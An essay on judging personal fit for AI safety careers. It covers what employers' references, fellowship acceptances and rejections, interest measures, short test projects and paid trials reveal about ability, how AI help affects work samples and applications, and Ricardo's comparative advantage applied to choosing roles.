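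Competition results are harder to interpret for engineers than for mathematicians, because a study that counts prizes and doctorates will miss most people who became excellent engineers. About one in 150 bronze medallists in the informatics olympiad, which tests programming and algorithms, later won a major scientific prize, roughly the same rate as for silver medallists in mathematics. But only 46% of the top informatics scorers in 2000 earned a doctorate, compared with 65% in mathematics.

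Engineers can often show an employer finished work early in their careers, which gives them an advantage over young researchers. A working tool with clear documentation is a sample of typical performance, though an employer still needs to ask who wrote which parts and how much help they had from AI.

### What do AI safety employers rely on?

AI safety employers most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong recommendation from a colleague who has worked with them. MATS's interviewees gave this more weight than credentials, interviews or even publications. They explained that experienced researchers have little time to supervise, so hiring someone who needs constant help is a serious mistake.

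A reference from someone who has watched a candidate work for months has clear advantages over an interview, because the referee has seen how the candidate behaves when an experiment fails and can often compare them with other newcomers. Employers give ordinary academic references much less weight because, according to one remark in the MATS report, "every professor says their students are brilliant."

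Nobody appears to have checked how well references predict performance in AI safety. Employers who hire mainly people they know learn very little about how well strangers would have done, so this way of hiring could seem excellent to them even if it overlooked many equally good applicants. If a newcomer has no reference from a well-known researcher, that mostly shows they haven't yet worked with one.

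Even a good referee may not know how much of the work was the candidate's own. Some employers told MATS that three months is often too short to tell whether a researcher can work independently or does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people. A short trial should show whether someone writes usable code or responds well to criticism, but it can show much less about whether they choose good research questions, because most questions take longer than that to prove worthwhile.

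A candidate's results also depend on where they worked. 80,000 Hours mentions a study in which star investment analysts tended to drop in the industry's rankings after changing firms.

### What do fellowship results show?

Many of the references that employers trust come from fellowships, which are hard to get into. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Some receive thousands of applications per round, so reviewers can spend little time on each.

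MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that 10% founded organisations in the field. These figures show that a MATS fellow has a good chance of staying in the field, but they are less informative about how well fellows do their jobs, since mediocre and excellent researchers both count as working on AI safety. Other programmes may have lower rates, because MATS is prestigious enough to choose among very strong applicants.

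The figures also don't measure how much the fellowship helped. If 60% of those fellows would have found AI safety jobs without it, the programme raised the rate by 20 percentage points, but if 78% would have, it raised the rate by only two. The 78% figure is more plausible here than it would be for ordinary applicants, because the programme picks people who already have relevant skills and want to work in the field.

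A fellowship could estimate its effect by comparing the applicants it narrowly admitted with those it narrowly rejected, as Wang and colleagues did with grants. To avoid the problem in the near-miss study, it would have to count everyone in both groups, including people who left the field.

Comparisons among fellows are also easy to misread. If a programme's highest-rated fellows did no better than its lowest-rated ones, range restriction may be the reason. If ratings have a correlation of 0.42 with performance across all applicants, the correlation among the top-rated 3% will be only about 0.16. The ratings could therefore be useful for choosing fellows even if they give almost no indication of which fellow will do best.

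### How much should one rejection or success change an estimate?

Suppose that before applying to a fellowship, Amira has no idea how she compares with the other applicants, so her best guess is that she is average. Suppose also that the fellowship ranks applicants with a method as good as a structured interview, which has a correlation of 0.42. The next table shows what she should guess afterwards, assuming that ratings and ability both follow bell curves.

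| Share of applicants accepted | Best guess after a rejection | Best guess after an acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 49th percentile | 83rd percentile |
| 20% | 44th percentile | 72nd percentile |
| 50% | 37th percentile | 63rd percentile |
| 80% | 28th percentile | 56th percentile |

A rejection from a programme that takes 3% of applicants should barely change her opinion of her own ability, because nearly everyone is rejected, including most of those who would have done well. Five such rejections would lower her best guess of where she ranks only to about the 45th percentile, even if each programme judged her independently. In practice they would probably see the same CV and writing sample, so the later rejections would add less evidence. A rejection from a programme that accepts most applicants should lower her estimate more.

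The stage at which an applicant is rejected also matters. If a fellowship invites the top 10% of applicants to a final round and accepts the top 3%, a rejected finalist should place herself at about the 74th percentile of all applicants. The result should encourage her more than it discourages her, although her rejection email may be identical to those sent to people rejected earlier.

An acceptance is much better evidence, but it is easy to overrate. If the programme's selection method had a correlation of only 0.2 with performance, which is about right for an unstructured interview, being among the 3% accepted would put Amira at the 67th percentile instead of the 83rd. These percentiles compare her with all applicants, and being at the 83rd would make her about average among the fellows.

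80,000 Hours suggests that if about half of the graduate students in a subject go into academia, a student in the top quarter could guess that they would be in the top half of academics. That is right if the better half of students stay. If staying has nothing to do with ability, the student would still be in the top quarter of academics.

One successful paper is weaker evidence than an acceptance from a very selective programme, because luck strongly affects a single paper's citations. If someone gets a fellowship because of a paper, and then a job interview because of the fellowship, these shouldn't be counted as three separate successes, since much of the evidence comes from the paper.

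People who already know a lot about their abilities should change their estimates less than Amira. An engineer with ten years of good work learns almost nothing from one failed coding test. At any level of experience, specific comments can be more useful than the decision itself. If a reviewer says that an experiment had no control group, the applicant can check and, if the reviewer is right, add one before applying again.

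## How much should interest and motivation count?

Newcomers who have some evidence of what they do well still have to decide how much enjoying the work should matter. Popular advice gives this great weight. The phrase "follow your passion" has become about nine times as common in English books since 1990, according to Government Executive's *‘Find Your Passion’ Is Awful Advice* (2018).

"Passion" can mean at least four things. People may like the subject enough to read about deceptive AI models in their spare time. They may enjoy the daily work, such as writing and debugging code. They may care about the outcome, which in AI safety means preventing a disaster. Or they may keep working for weeks when nobody is checking on them. Someone can have one of these without the others. A person who has read widely about deceptive models may hate debugging, and someone who worries a lot about AI may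 get nothing done without a manager's deadlines.

Psychologists have mostly studied whether people like a subject or a type of activity. They have much less evidence on whether caring about an outcome makes people better at a job.

### Do interested people perform better?

Researchers usually sort interests into six types proposed by the psychologist John Holland: Realistic (practical and technical work), Investigative (science), Artistic, Social (teaching and caring), Enterprising (persuading people) and Conventional (organizing data). A person gets a score for each type. Researchers can then compare a single score with how well the person performs, or measure how closely all six match the job's profile.

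*Are you interested?* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2011) combined 74 studies and found a correlation of only 0.14 between single interest scores and job performance. *Vocational Interests and Performance* (Nye, Su and colleagues, 2012) combined 60 studies and found that the match between a person's interests and their job predicted performance better than interest scores alone. *Impact of Interest Congruence on Study Outcomes* (Ertl, Hartmann and Wunderlich, 2022) reports the 2012 review's correlations for employees as 0.30 between match and performance and 0.36 between match and persistence. Because the 2011 and 2012 reviews seemed to disagree about the value of a match, Nye and colleagues (2017) did a larger review of 92 studies, *Interest congruence and performance*.

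The last column of the table assumes that interest and results both follow bell curves.

| Measure of interest | Result | Correlation | Chance that someone above average on interest is above average on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score (2011) | Job performance | 0.14 | 54% |
| Interest scores alone (2017) | Performance | 0.16 | 55% |
| Test designed for a particular job (2011) | Job performance | 0.23 | 57% |
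| Match between person and work (2017) | Performance | 0.32 | 60% |
| Match between person and work (2012) | Persistence | 0.36 | 62% |

The reviews disagree less than they first appear to, because the figures of 0.14 and 0.16 both describe interest scores on their own and are almost the same. A single score leaves out a person's other interests. If two people have equally strong Investigative interests but one also has very strong Social interests, a year of solitary theoretical work would probably suit them differently, even though their Investigative scores alone would suggest they'd do equally well. Van Iddekinge and colleagues' own results fit this explanation, because tests designed for a particular job, which tend to cover several interests, predicted performance better than scores for one of Holland's types (0.23 compared with 0.10).

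Few people take up work they would hate, so studies of workers mostly miss the lowest levels of interest. This range restriction may make even the higher figures too low for someone comparing very different jobs, and Van Iddekinge and colleagues didn't correct for it. If accountants' interest in accounting varies 70% as much as the general public's, a correlation of 0.23 among accountants corresponds to about 0.32 in the whole population. Interest predicted performance in training (0.26) better than performance on the job, so it may matter more for newcomers, who have a lot to learn.

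80,000 Hours has told readers that career tests based on matching interests predict performance very weakly or not at all. The 2017 review suggests this is too pessimistic. Its figure of 0.32 is about the same as Sackett and colleagues' estimate for cognitive tests, although the two teams used different methods.

Many of the underlying studies were crude, however. Some compared only one of a person's six interests with one feature of the job or course, as Ertl and colleagues point out. They used all six in a study that followed 10,226 German students from their first year at university. Whether students finished their degrees depended more on how similar their interests were to their fellow students' than on how well those interests matched the job they wanted. For grades, the match with the job mattered more. A newcomer who shares few interests with the people at an AI safety reading group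 may therefore have learned something about whether they will stay in the field, but less about how good they would be at the work.

### Will people enjoy work that interests them?

Interest predicts performance better than it predicts enjoyment. Kevin Hoff, a psychologist at the University of Houston, and his colleagues reviewed 105 studies of 39,602 people. They found a correlation of 0.19 between how well people's interests matched their jobs and how satisfied they were at work, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.21. Someone whose interests match their job better than average therefore has about a 56% chance of being more satisfied than average. Earlier reviews found no significant link among workers, but they covered far fewer studies and could easily have missed a small effect.

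In Fickman's *Job Interest Not a Big Predictor of Job Satisfaction*, Hoff explains that satisfaction also depends on the organisation, the supervisor, colleagues and pay. He thinks people can be very satisfied in any job they don't hate if those are good.

Part of the weak correlation may come from reducing fit to a single number. An engineer who wants to code three days a week but gets one has the same two-day gap as an engineer who wants one day but gets three, though the gap may bother one of them much more than the other. *Misfit matters* (2021) often found such differences in two large samples. Satisfaction was also sometimes higher when people had a strong interest in a kind of work and a job that offered a lot of it than when they had a weak interest and a job that offered little, though both groups were well matched.

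People can misjudge how much they will enjoy AI safety work for the same reasons. A newcomer who loved a three-month project on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, may mostly have loved having a kind, attentive mentor. If she then takes an interpretability job under a manager who ignores her, she may enjoy it much less than she expected. Someone who was miserable in a badly supervised project could make the opposite mistake and give up a kind of work that suits him.

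### Do people find their interests or develop them?

Some people reject a kind of work because it didn't excite them at first. Psychologist Paul O'Keefe told Government Executive about a student who goes from lab to lab looking for a research topic that feels like her passion. She assumes the right topic would overwhelm her with emotion as she walked in.

*Implicit Theories of Interest* (O'Keefe, Dweck and Walton, 2018) reports five studies comparing people who think interests are fixed and only need to be found with people who think interests develop. In the first three, people with the fixed view were less interested in topics outside their existing interests, whether the researchers measured their views or influenced them experimentally. In the fourth, people with the fixed view were more likely to expect limitless motivation once they found their passion, and they didn't foresee difficulties.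 In the fifth, the researchers induced one view or the other and then introduced people to a new interest. When the material became hard, interest fell significantly more among those induced to hold the fixed view.

O'Keefe and his colleagues later tried to change students' views outside the laboratory. The University of Exeter's *Liberal arts students taught to adopt ‘growth mindset of interest’ perform better* describes their two trials with about 750 first-year liberal arts students in Singapore. Some students spent 30 minutes online reading and writing about how interests grow, while the others learned study skills. By the end of the year, the first group were more interested in their compulsory maths and science courses and got higher grades in them. The gains were largest among students who had said they weren't "a maths or science person". Someone trying out AI safety research can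 leave before their interest has time to grow, which these students couldn't do because their courses were compulsory.

Other evidence is less encouraging. *A Growth Mind-Set Intervention Improves Interest but Not Academic Performance* describes a related trial with 491 students in introductory computer science classes. Four online sessions raised their interest in the field but had no significant overall effect on their grades. *Can You Develop New Interests?* criticises the questions O'Keefe and colleagues used to measure people's views, because respondents understood the word "change" in different ways. This objection doesn't affect the experiments that induced a view in participants. The replacement questions were also unreliable.

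Adults' broad interests are also fairly stable. People's profiles across Holland's six types usually change little between the ages of about 22 and 34. A person with strong scientific interests who has never run a machine learning experiment may well come to enjoy it, but someone who has always preferred persuading people over analysing data probably shouldn't count on coming to enjoy it.

### Why interest can be a misleading sign of ability

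People tend to become interested in things they think they are good at. *The Interrelatedness of Gender-Stereotypical Interest Profiles and Students' Gender-Role Orientation* summarises a well-known theory of career development in which confidence increases interest, and interest and performance affect each other. One study found that students' interest in mathematics and their achievement in it had small effects on each other. Patzl cites research by Neubauer and Hofer (2021) indicating that career interests depend mainly on the abilities people think they have, rather than those they actually have.

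Interest is weaker evidence of talent when it reflects how able people think they are, because self-ratings of intelligence correlate at only about 0.3 with test scores. If interest correlated at 0.5 with self-rated ability and had no other link to true ability, its correlation with true ability would be 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15.

A beginner may dislike running experiments because he wrongly believes he is bad at it. This is more likely with hard tasks, where people tend to underrate themselves. Because confidence can affect enthusiasm, anyone who treats the two as separate signs of good fit is partly counting the same evidence twice.

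### Is "fit" an excuse for doing what you already like?

*Personal fit is different from the thing that you already like* (Joris, 2024) describes newcomers to effective altruism who wanted to work on climate change or gender equality. They had studied the subject and felt motivated, so they concluded that they were an excellent fit and that this work must be the best thing they could do. Joris suspects that many had overestimated their fit or underestimated how much careers differ in importance. Like 80,000 Hours, the post recommends judging importance before fit. A commenter, Mjreard, adds that fit is easy to exaggerate because it is imprecise and people can claim special knowledge of their own fit.

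Other commenters defended motivation as part of fit. Amber Dawn imagined a climate campaigner who switches to AI safety out of duty. Even if able to excel, this person would be competing with people who already have expertise and find it easier to work hard because the subject interests them. Lorenzo Buonanno pointed out that people rarely give Joris's warning to those who work on interpretability because they already liked it. The criticism is fair, since a love of programming can distort someone's judgement as easily as a love of nature can.

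80,000 Hours doesn't consider gut-level motivation a reliable predictor of success, but thinks a lack of excitement should make people hesitate. It almost never recommends a career someone dislikes, because success usually takes years and they would probably quit first. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gives enjoyment slightly more weight. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, he says that enjoying work and finding it sustainable help predict whether someone will become very good at it.

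Their argument should apply most strongly to self-directed research, where a person may go months without a deadline or a clear result. Many people in the field would say such research fails without strong interest, which is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it. The reviews mostly cover employees and students, who have managers and exam dates to keep them going.

The reviews allow a rough estimate of how much enthusiasm could matter. Suppose again that researchers' output is log-normal and that its logarithm has a standard deviation of 1. If interest match has a correlation of 0.32 with that logarithm, and the correlation is entirely causal, someone whose match is one standard deviation better would produce e^0.32, or about 1.4 times as much. That could easily decide between two similarly important jobs. But to compensate for a job being a third as important, the match would have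 to be 3.4 standard deviations better, which is roughly the difference between the 5th and 95th percentiles. So Joris is right that liking a subject seldom justifies taking a much less important job, at least if the difference in importance is well established.

This estimate covers only how much people produce while they stay in a role. Someone who does 1.2 units of good a year and quits after two years does 2.4 units, while someone who does 0.9 units a year for eight years does 7.2. Disliking a role may reduce someone's impact more by making them quit than by making them work badly.

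### When someone has one kind of motivation but lacks another

Hannah is frightened of what advanced AI might do and can run experiments on language models, but she dislikes the work. Her fear may get her through a hard month, but it's unclear whether it could keep her going for five years, because the research on interests doesn't show that caring about an outcome can replace liking the work.

Someone who dislikes her research work first needs to know what she dislikes about it. If she started six weeks ago and spends most days stuck on software errors, she may just dislike feeling incompetent, and that could fade as she improves. If she has run experiments competently for a year, with a good supervisor, and still puts them off every morning, she probably shouldn't wait for a passion to develop. Explaining technical findings to legislators or managing researchers might also contribute to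 AI safety and suit her better, even if research has more prestige.

Viktor has the opposite problem. He would do research unpaid, but he doesn't much care whether it makes AI safer. On a team whose research lead chooses the questions, this may hardly matter, and he could achieve more than a colleague who worries constantly about AI and hates coding. He would be a riskier choice as research lead because he would tend to pick the questions he found most interesting. If he is 1.6 times as productive as a typical researcher but only half his work is relevant to safety, he produces 0.8 units of useful work, compared with 0.9 for a typical researcher who keeps 90% of their work relevant. Some of Viktor's other projects might also make AI models more capable without making them safer.

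Before starting each project, he could agree with a colleague on a result that would show the project was no longer useful for safety. If he got that result and immediately thought of a new reason to carry on, his colleague should suspect he was making the kind of excuse Joris describes.

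## How can you test your fit before committing?

Anyone unsure whether a kind of work suits them can usually try a small piece of it before leaving a job or moving to another city. 80,000 Hours suggests a "ladder" of tests that starts with the least demanding and continues only while the person is still unsure.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Read about the job and ask an AI model what it is like | 2–5 hours |
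| Talk to someone who does it | 2 hours |
| Ask a friend for an outside view | 2 hours |
| Talk to three more people in the field and read a book or two | 20 hours |
| Do a project, volunteer or apply for jobs | 1–4 weeks |
| Take a placement, an internship or a degree | 2–24 months |

The first four steps take less than a working week and mostly help rule out roles. Hearing a policy adviser describe a typical day may put someone off the job, but it reveals little about whether they would do it well. People who have hired for the role are more useful to talk to, because they can name the traits that matter most and say how a newcomer compares. 80,000 Hours recommends averaging at least five such opinions.

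Some people skip the easy first steps, such as those who apply for a master's degree in economics before they have read a textbook. Others never move beyond those steps. Neel Nanda, who mentors MATS fellows and wrote *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), often sees people from academic backgrounds read papers for months before writing any code. He would limit the initial study to one month, and thinks a weekend project teaches people more about whether they want to do interpretability research than a lot of reading does.

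Applying for jobs also tests your fit, and the employer does most of the assessment. METR's hiring process can include a code screen, take-home tests, interviews and an in-person trial, so an applicant who gets far learns a lot from one application. BlueDot, a course provider, reports in *Should you do an AI safety research / engineering project?* that hiring managers don't hold an earlier rejection against people who reapply. It advises anyone who already has a strong portfolio to apply first and do a project later.

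### What makes a short project a good test?

A project is most informative if it has a real task, a deadline, a standard set beforehand and a judge who knows the field. Without a standard, people can call almost any result a success or a failure, depending on how optimistic they are. The next table gives an example for each of four kinds of work.

| Work | Task and deadline | Standard | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
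| Research | Reproduce one result from a recent paper and check it on a second model, in two weeks | A stranger can rerun the code, and the write-up says what result would have disproved the claim | A researcher who has used the method |
| Engineering | Fix a reported fault in software that safety researchers use, in one week | The maintainers accept the fix without rewriting it | A maintainer |
| Policy writing | Answer a government consultation on AI in two pages, before it closes | A non-technical reader can say what the government should do and why | Someone who has worked in that part of government |
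| Operations | Run a one-day workshop for 30 people, with four weeks to prepare | It stays within budget, and no speaker or supplier has to chase the organiser | An experienced operations lead |

For research, Nanda recommends starting with two to four weeks of throwaway projects that take one to five days each, without worrying about whether the results are new. He then recommends longer projects in sprints of one or two weeks, dropping the project by default after each sprint unless it looks really promising. He also recommends spending at least an hour after each project working out what went wrong. A series of small projects also shows how fast someone improves, which 80,000 Hours thinks is probably a better guide to long-term success than their current level.

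Policy work is harder to test in this way. *Two cheap ways to test your fit for policy work* offers exercises that fit into a weekend. They can show whether someone enjoys the reading and writing, but not how they would get on with a hostile committee. The employers MATS interviewed valued time inside a real policy process, such as in a congressional office, far more than a policy project done in isolation.

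A judge can't see how much you enjoyed a project, so enjoyment deserves a separate note. *List of short term less than 15 hours biosecurity projects* asks people to spend 15 minutes after a project listing what they liked and disliked about the process.

### The consultancy trial

In one of the better-documented work tests in AI safety, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026, *How much technical talent is there?*) examined whether machine learning consultancies could do technical safety work. They approached 97 firms, 20 applied, and they invited eight to a three-day trial in July or August 2025. Each firm put the equivalent of two full-time staff on the task. Most charged their usual rates of $45 to $350 an hour, and two worked for free.

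The staff had to extend a method for removing knowledge from an AI model, build it into an existing set of tests, and report their progress daily. Two machine learning researchers then scored each submission independently. Technical correctness counted for 40% of the score, experimental rigour for 25%, code quality and communication for 15% each, and extras for up to 10%.

Three of the eight firms scored above 90% and earned a recommendation for safety work. Two scored between 50% and 70% and got a conditional recommendation, and three scored below 50% and got none. Scores this far apart make a test useful, since a task on which everyone scored 75% would not help anyone choose.

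The trial is a limited model for individuals. It assessed eight firms that wanted the work, and firms can pick their best staff for a trial. Even the strong firms preferred to have a senior safety researcher set the direction, so the trial measured how well they carried out a plan, not whether they could devise one.

The researchers also gave the task to two AI models from summer 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which scored between 30% and 40%. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so these scores don't show what AI can do now.

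A newcomer can copy most of this design. People are most likely to leave out the score sheet, which the judge should write before the project begins.

### How to combine several results

Work samples have a correlation of only about 0.33 with later performance in ordinary jobs, so one project settles very little. Several projects can settle more, because luck, such as an easy topic or a bad cold, tends to cancel out in an average. If k tests each have a correlation of r with later performance, and their errors are independent, their average has a correlation of:

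r√k ÷ √(1 + (k − 1)r²)

The formula works because ability contributes equally to every test, so averaging k tests preserves its contribution while reducing the variance of the errors to 1/k. If each test has a correlation of 0.33 with job performance, the average of four has a correlation of about 0.57. Someone who scores above average on one such test has about a 61% chance of being better than average at the job. For someone whose average over four tests is above the norm, the chance is about 69%.

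In practice, tests share errors. A mentor who likes someone may be too generous about all four of their projects. If the same AI model writes most of the code each time, all four results partly reflect the model's ability. No number of two-week projects can show whether a person would still be working hard after a year. The last column below shows the results if the errors of any two tests have a correlation of 0.5.

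| Number of tests | Correlation with performance, independent errors | Correlation with performance, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Two tests with independent errors are therefore better than eight that share this much error. With this much shared error, the correlation would never rise above about 0.44, however many tests someone took.

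Schons and colleagues searched CVs for machine learning talent using three keyword filters and three AI models, and allowed for the possibility that several of these would misjudge the same difficult CVs. On 585 CVs that people had already rated, the best single method was right 87% of the time and all six combined were right 89% of the time. The gain was small partly because some of the other methods were less accurate. A newcomer's test projects can share errors too, so they would probably learn most from a second project by changing the judge, the type of task and the people they work with.

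### When is another test worth its cost?

A test is useful only if it could change what a person does. Its value is the chance that it changes the decision, multiplied by the average gain when it does. 80,000 Hours' *Career exploration* defines the "information value" of trying a job in much the same way.

Nadia could do 10 units of good a year in operations. In research she would do 16 if it suited her and 2 if it didn't, and she thinks these equally likely, so she should expect 9. With no more information, she should choose operations. If a three-month placement would settle the question, there is a 50% chance that she would move into research and do 6 more units a year than in operations. That is an expected gain of 3 units a year, or 6 units if she plans to stay in her next job for two years. She would lose 2.5 units of operations work during the placement, so the expected net benefit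 is 3.5 units.

A conversation might do better. In *When To Find More Information*, David Manheim, who wrote his dissertation on this subject, describes someone who sees a 50% chance that they would enjoy finance. They would know for certain after a summer internship, but 15 minutes with someone in the industry might move their estimate to 90% or 10%. A conversation that informative would be worth 4.6 units to Nadia over two years and take very little effort. The placement would then add only 1.4 units, too little to justify doing it. If she expected to stay for five years, the placement would add 3.5 units and be worth doing.

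Few conversations are that informative, especially about ability. If Nadia's conversation moved her estimate only to 60% or 40%, it would be worth 0.4 units over two years. If it moved the estimate only to 55% or 45%, it would be worth nothing for the decision, even if it were interesting and accurate, because she would choose operations either way.

According to 80,000 Hours, the best paths to try are those that might turn out much better than your current favourite, that you are very unsure about, and that you can learn about quickly. A year in corporate consulting often fails the second criterion, because many people who consider it are already fairly sure they don't want to stay. *How to make career decisions and have impact* suggests looking for tests whose results you can't predict.

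80,000 Hours also points out that finding a path twice as good as the present one could justify spending up to half a career on the search. That limit applies only if the search is certain to succeed.

### Four weeks or three months?

Some employers MATS interviewed found three months too short to judge how independently someone works. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them see four or five times as many people. The shorter trials would be purely for hiring and would produce less research.

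Seeing more people can make up for judging each of them less accurately. Suppose an organisation with one vacancy can watch either ten people for three months or 45 people for four weeks, and hires whoever does best. If performance over three months correlates at 0.6 with later performance, performance over four weeks needs a correlation of only about 0.42 to produce an equally good hire on average. This assumes the 45 are as able as the ten, though an organisation would normally start with its most promising applicants.

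The right length for a trial also depends on the job. The consultancy trial took three days to separate firms that could carry out someone else's plan from firms that couldn't. But Nanda says that researchers often spend more than half of a project trying to work out what is happening and what their plan is, so a four-week trial of a research lead could end before there was a plan to judge. Nobody seems to have followed people from both kinds of trial to see which better predicted later performance.

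MATS partly avoids the choice between a short trial and a longer one. Its main programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks, after which fellows can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months with more independence. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, about 80% of recent applicants for this extension were successful. Getting an extension is therefore weak evidence of ability, but the work a fellow does during it can be strong evidence.

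A fellow who wants to know sooner could ask the mentor to let them make all the decisions for the last three weeks. Nanda was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made to the people he supervised, which suggests that the results of a mentored project are partly due to the mentor. Fellows can also ask for a written assessment that covers research taste, speed, communication and independence separately. MATS recommends that programmes provide one.

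### What does a project show if AI did half the work?

Someone can build a working tool by thinking hard about its design or by typing three sentences and accepting whatever an AI model produces. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, looked for this difference among 10,419 people who practised on Codeforces, a programming website. Yao couldn't observe AI use directly, so the study relied on likely signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt.

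Among people with no record of entering two elite contests that ban AI, those whose practice showed stronger traces of an AI-like pattern improved slightly more slowly. Contest entrants with stronger traces showed no clear slowdown. In one of the contests, recent entrants whose practice had shifted furthest towards that pattern tended to be on higher-scoring teams, though that result was borderline. AI may have replaced practice for some people and improved it for others, and you couldn't tell which from their practice records alone.

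*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes two experiments. In one, software engineers who learned a new library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz. In the other, access to an AI assistant raised scores on an unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations. In both, people who used AI for explanations did better than those who had it do the work, although this may partly reflect who chose each approach. Someone who delegates a whole test project may therefore miss the learning it was supposed to measure.

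AI can also distort people's opinions of their own work. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes an experiment in which participants with AI help scored about three points higher but overestimated their scores by about four.

Employers have the same difficulty. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes a test that more than 1,000 applicants for engineering jobs at Anthropic have taken. It used to work very well, identifying several recent graduates with thin CVs who became some of the team's best engineers. Then Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score within the two-hour limit. Hume replaced the test with puzzles in a strange, tiny programming language, which worked better but were much less like the job.

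Banning AI from a project would make it unrealistic too, since nearly everyone in the field works with AI. A reasonable compromise is for the newcomer to use AI as people do on the job, and for the judge to look at why they chose the experiment, which of the model's suggestions they rejected, and how they checked its code. Elicit says in *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* that it is conspicuous when a candidate can't review AI-written code properly. After the project, the newcomer could spend an hour without AI, explaining the work to the judge and changing one part of it.

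AI has also made written applications less useful as tests of fit. After a freelancing website introduced an AI tool for writing cover letters, the correlation between how well a letter matched the job and whether the employer responded fell by 52% (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025, *Signaling in the Age of AI*). In another study, giving applicants ChatGPT increased evaluators' errors by 4–9% on average (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026, *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*). Evaluators became more accurate about applicants from non-English-speaking countries, because there AI helped experts more than non-experts. A rejection based only on a cover letter is therefore weaker evidence of poor fit than it used to be, and applicants should pay more attention to how they do once an employer has seen their work.

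### Who can afford to test?

Four weeks of full-time work is about 160 hours. Someone with savings can do that in a month, while someone with a full-time job and eight free hours a week needs 20 weeks. Looking for work in the field can also take months. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* describes a search in which the writer treated paid work as a side project for six months and ended with some promising leads but no confirmed contract.

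Paid tests reduce the problem. *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* describes a group that paid 50 applicants about $200 each to write a research proposal in four hours, then graded the proposals anonymously. One founder thought this test and references were the best evidence of research ability in the whole process. The autumn 2026 MATS fellowship pays $5,000 a month for ten weeks and covers housing, meals and travel, but few applicants get into programmes like this, so they aren't a reliable source of income. Nanda also mentions grants for people changing careers.

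For someone with little money, it may be best to start with conversations, then do a weekend project, then apply to everything that pays, skipping the month of unpaid work in between. 80,000 Hours says people should try a risky path only if they could cope financially with its failure and have a backup plan. Some careers are also hard to re-enter. For example, a scientist who leaves academia after a doctorate to try policy may not be able to return.

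Employers who give credit for unpaid projects partly reward people for having savings. An applicant who built something on Sunday evenings should therefore say how many hours it took, so that employers don't compare it with a project that took someone else three months full-time.

### When to stop

80,000 Hours advises people to stop testing when their best guess stops changing or when they have used up the time they set aside. But a guess can also stop changing because every test repeats the same evidence, for example when all your advisers have read the same few blog posts. A useful safeguard is Manheim's question of whether any answer you might get would change your decision. If a frank conversation with a stranger in the field could still change it, it is too early to stop.

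Manheim suggests a rough budget of up to 5% of what is at stake. For a whole career, that is about two years. But people aged 25 to 34 typically change jobs every three years, and 5% of that is about eight weeks, which is enough for the quick steps and one serious project.

People who wait until they feel sure may wait indefinitely. Manheim suggests a coin flip for anyone who still can't decide. The economist Steven Levitt persuaded 22,500 people who were torn over a big life change to do this. According to 80,000 Hours, those who made a change on an important question ended up 2.2 points happier on a ten-point scale, though the organization wouldn't be surprised if a repeat study found a smaller effect.

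The job itself is then a much better test than any project. A new research manager might list on the first day what would count as a bad start, such as researchers cancelling their weekly meetings, and check the list after six months. Karnofsky has proposed milestones for judging progress over longer periods.

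## When should you take a job that is not the one you do best?

You may do more good in a job other than the one you do best. This happens when other people could do your best job almost as well as you, but nobody else could do the other job. Your comparative advantage is the job you should do, given the jobs that you and everyone else could do.

Ricardo illustrated the idea with trade between two countries in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He supposed that Portugal would need 80 men for a year to make some wine and 90 to make some cloth, while England would need 120 for the same wine and 100 for the same cloth. Portugal is better at both. Together, the countries would need 390 men if each made its own wine and cloth, but only 360 if Portugal made all the wine and England all the cloth.

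Ricardo applied the same argument to individuals in a footnote to his chapter *On Foreign Trade*. Two men can both make hats and shoes, and one of them is 20% better at hats and 33% better at shoes. Suppose the weaker man can make 30 hats or 30 pairs of shoes a month, and the better man 36 hats or 40 pairs. If the better man makes only shoes and the weaker man only hats, they finish 40 pairs and 30 hats. If the better man instead made the 30 hats and spent the remaining sixth of the month on shoes, while the weaker man made only shoes, they would finish the same number of hats but only about 37 pairs.

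### Carlie and Dave

Todd adapted the idea to careers in 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* (2018). He imagined two people choosing between research and outreach, and gave the units of good each would do.

| Person | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If both roles have useful work for any number of people, Carlie and Dave should both do outreach, for a total of 11 units. Each can choose the job in which they would achieve most, without considering the other's choice.

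Now suppose that a second person in either role would add nothing. If Carlie does outreach and Dave does research, they produce 7 + 1 = 8 units. If they swap roles, they produce 2 + 4 = 6. Dave should therefore do research, even though he would achieve four times as much in outreach and Carlie is twice as good a researcher.

This answer depends on how much research is worth compared with outreach. If research were worth three times as much as the table assumes, both arrangements would produce 10 units, and if it were worth more than that, Carlie should do the research. Estimates of importance are often wrong by that much, so two people dividing jobs this way should check whether a different estimate would reverse the decision.

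### Adding or multiplying

Carlie's and Dave's combined impact may not be the sum of their outputs. Good research may achieve nothing if nobody hears about it, and outreach may achieve nothing if there is no research to report. The simplest model of this multiplies research by outreach. If Carlie does the research and Dave does the outreach, the total is 2 × 4 = 8. If they swap, it is 1 × 7 = 7, so under this model Carlie should do the research.

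The same numbers give other answers under other assumptions:

| How the work combines | Carlie in outreach, Dave in research | Carlie in research, Dave in outreach | Both in outreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs add, unlimited places | 8 | 6 | **11** |
| Outputs add, one useful place in each role | **8** | 6 | 7 |
| Returns diminish gradually (square roots) | **3.6** | 3.4 | 3.3 |
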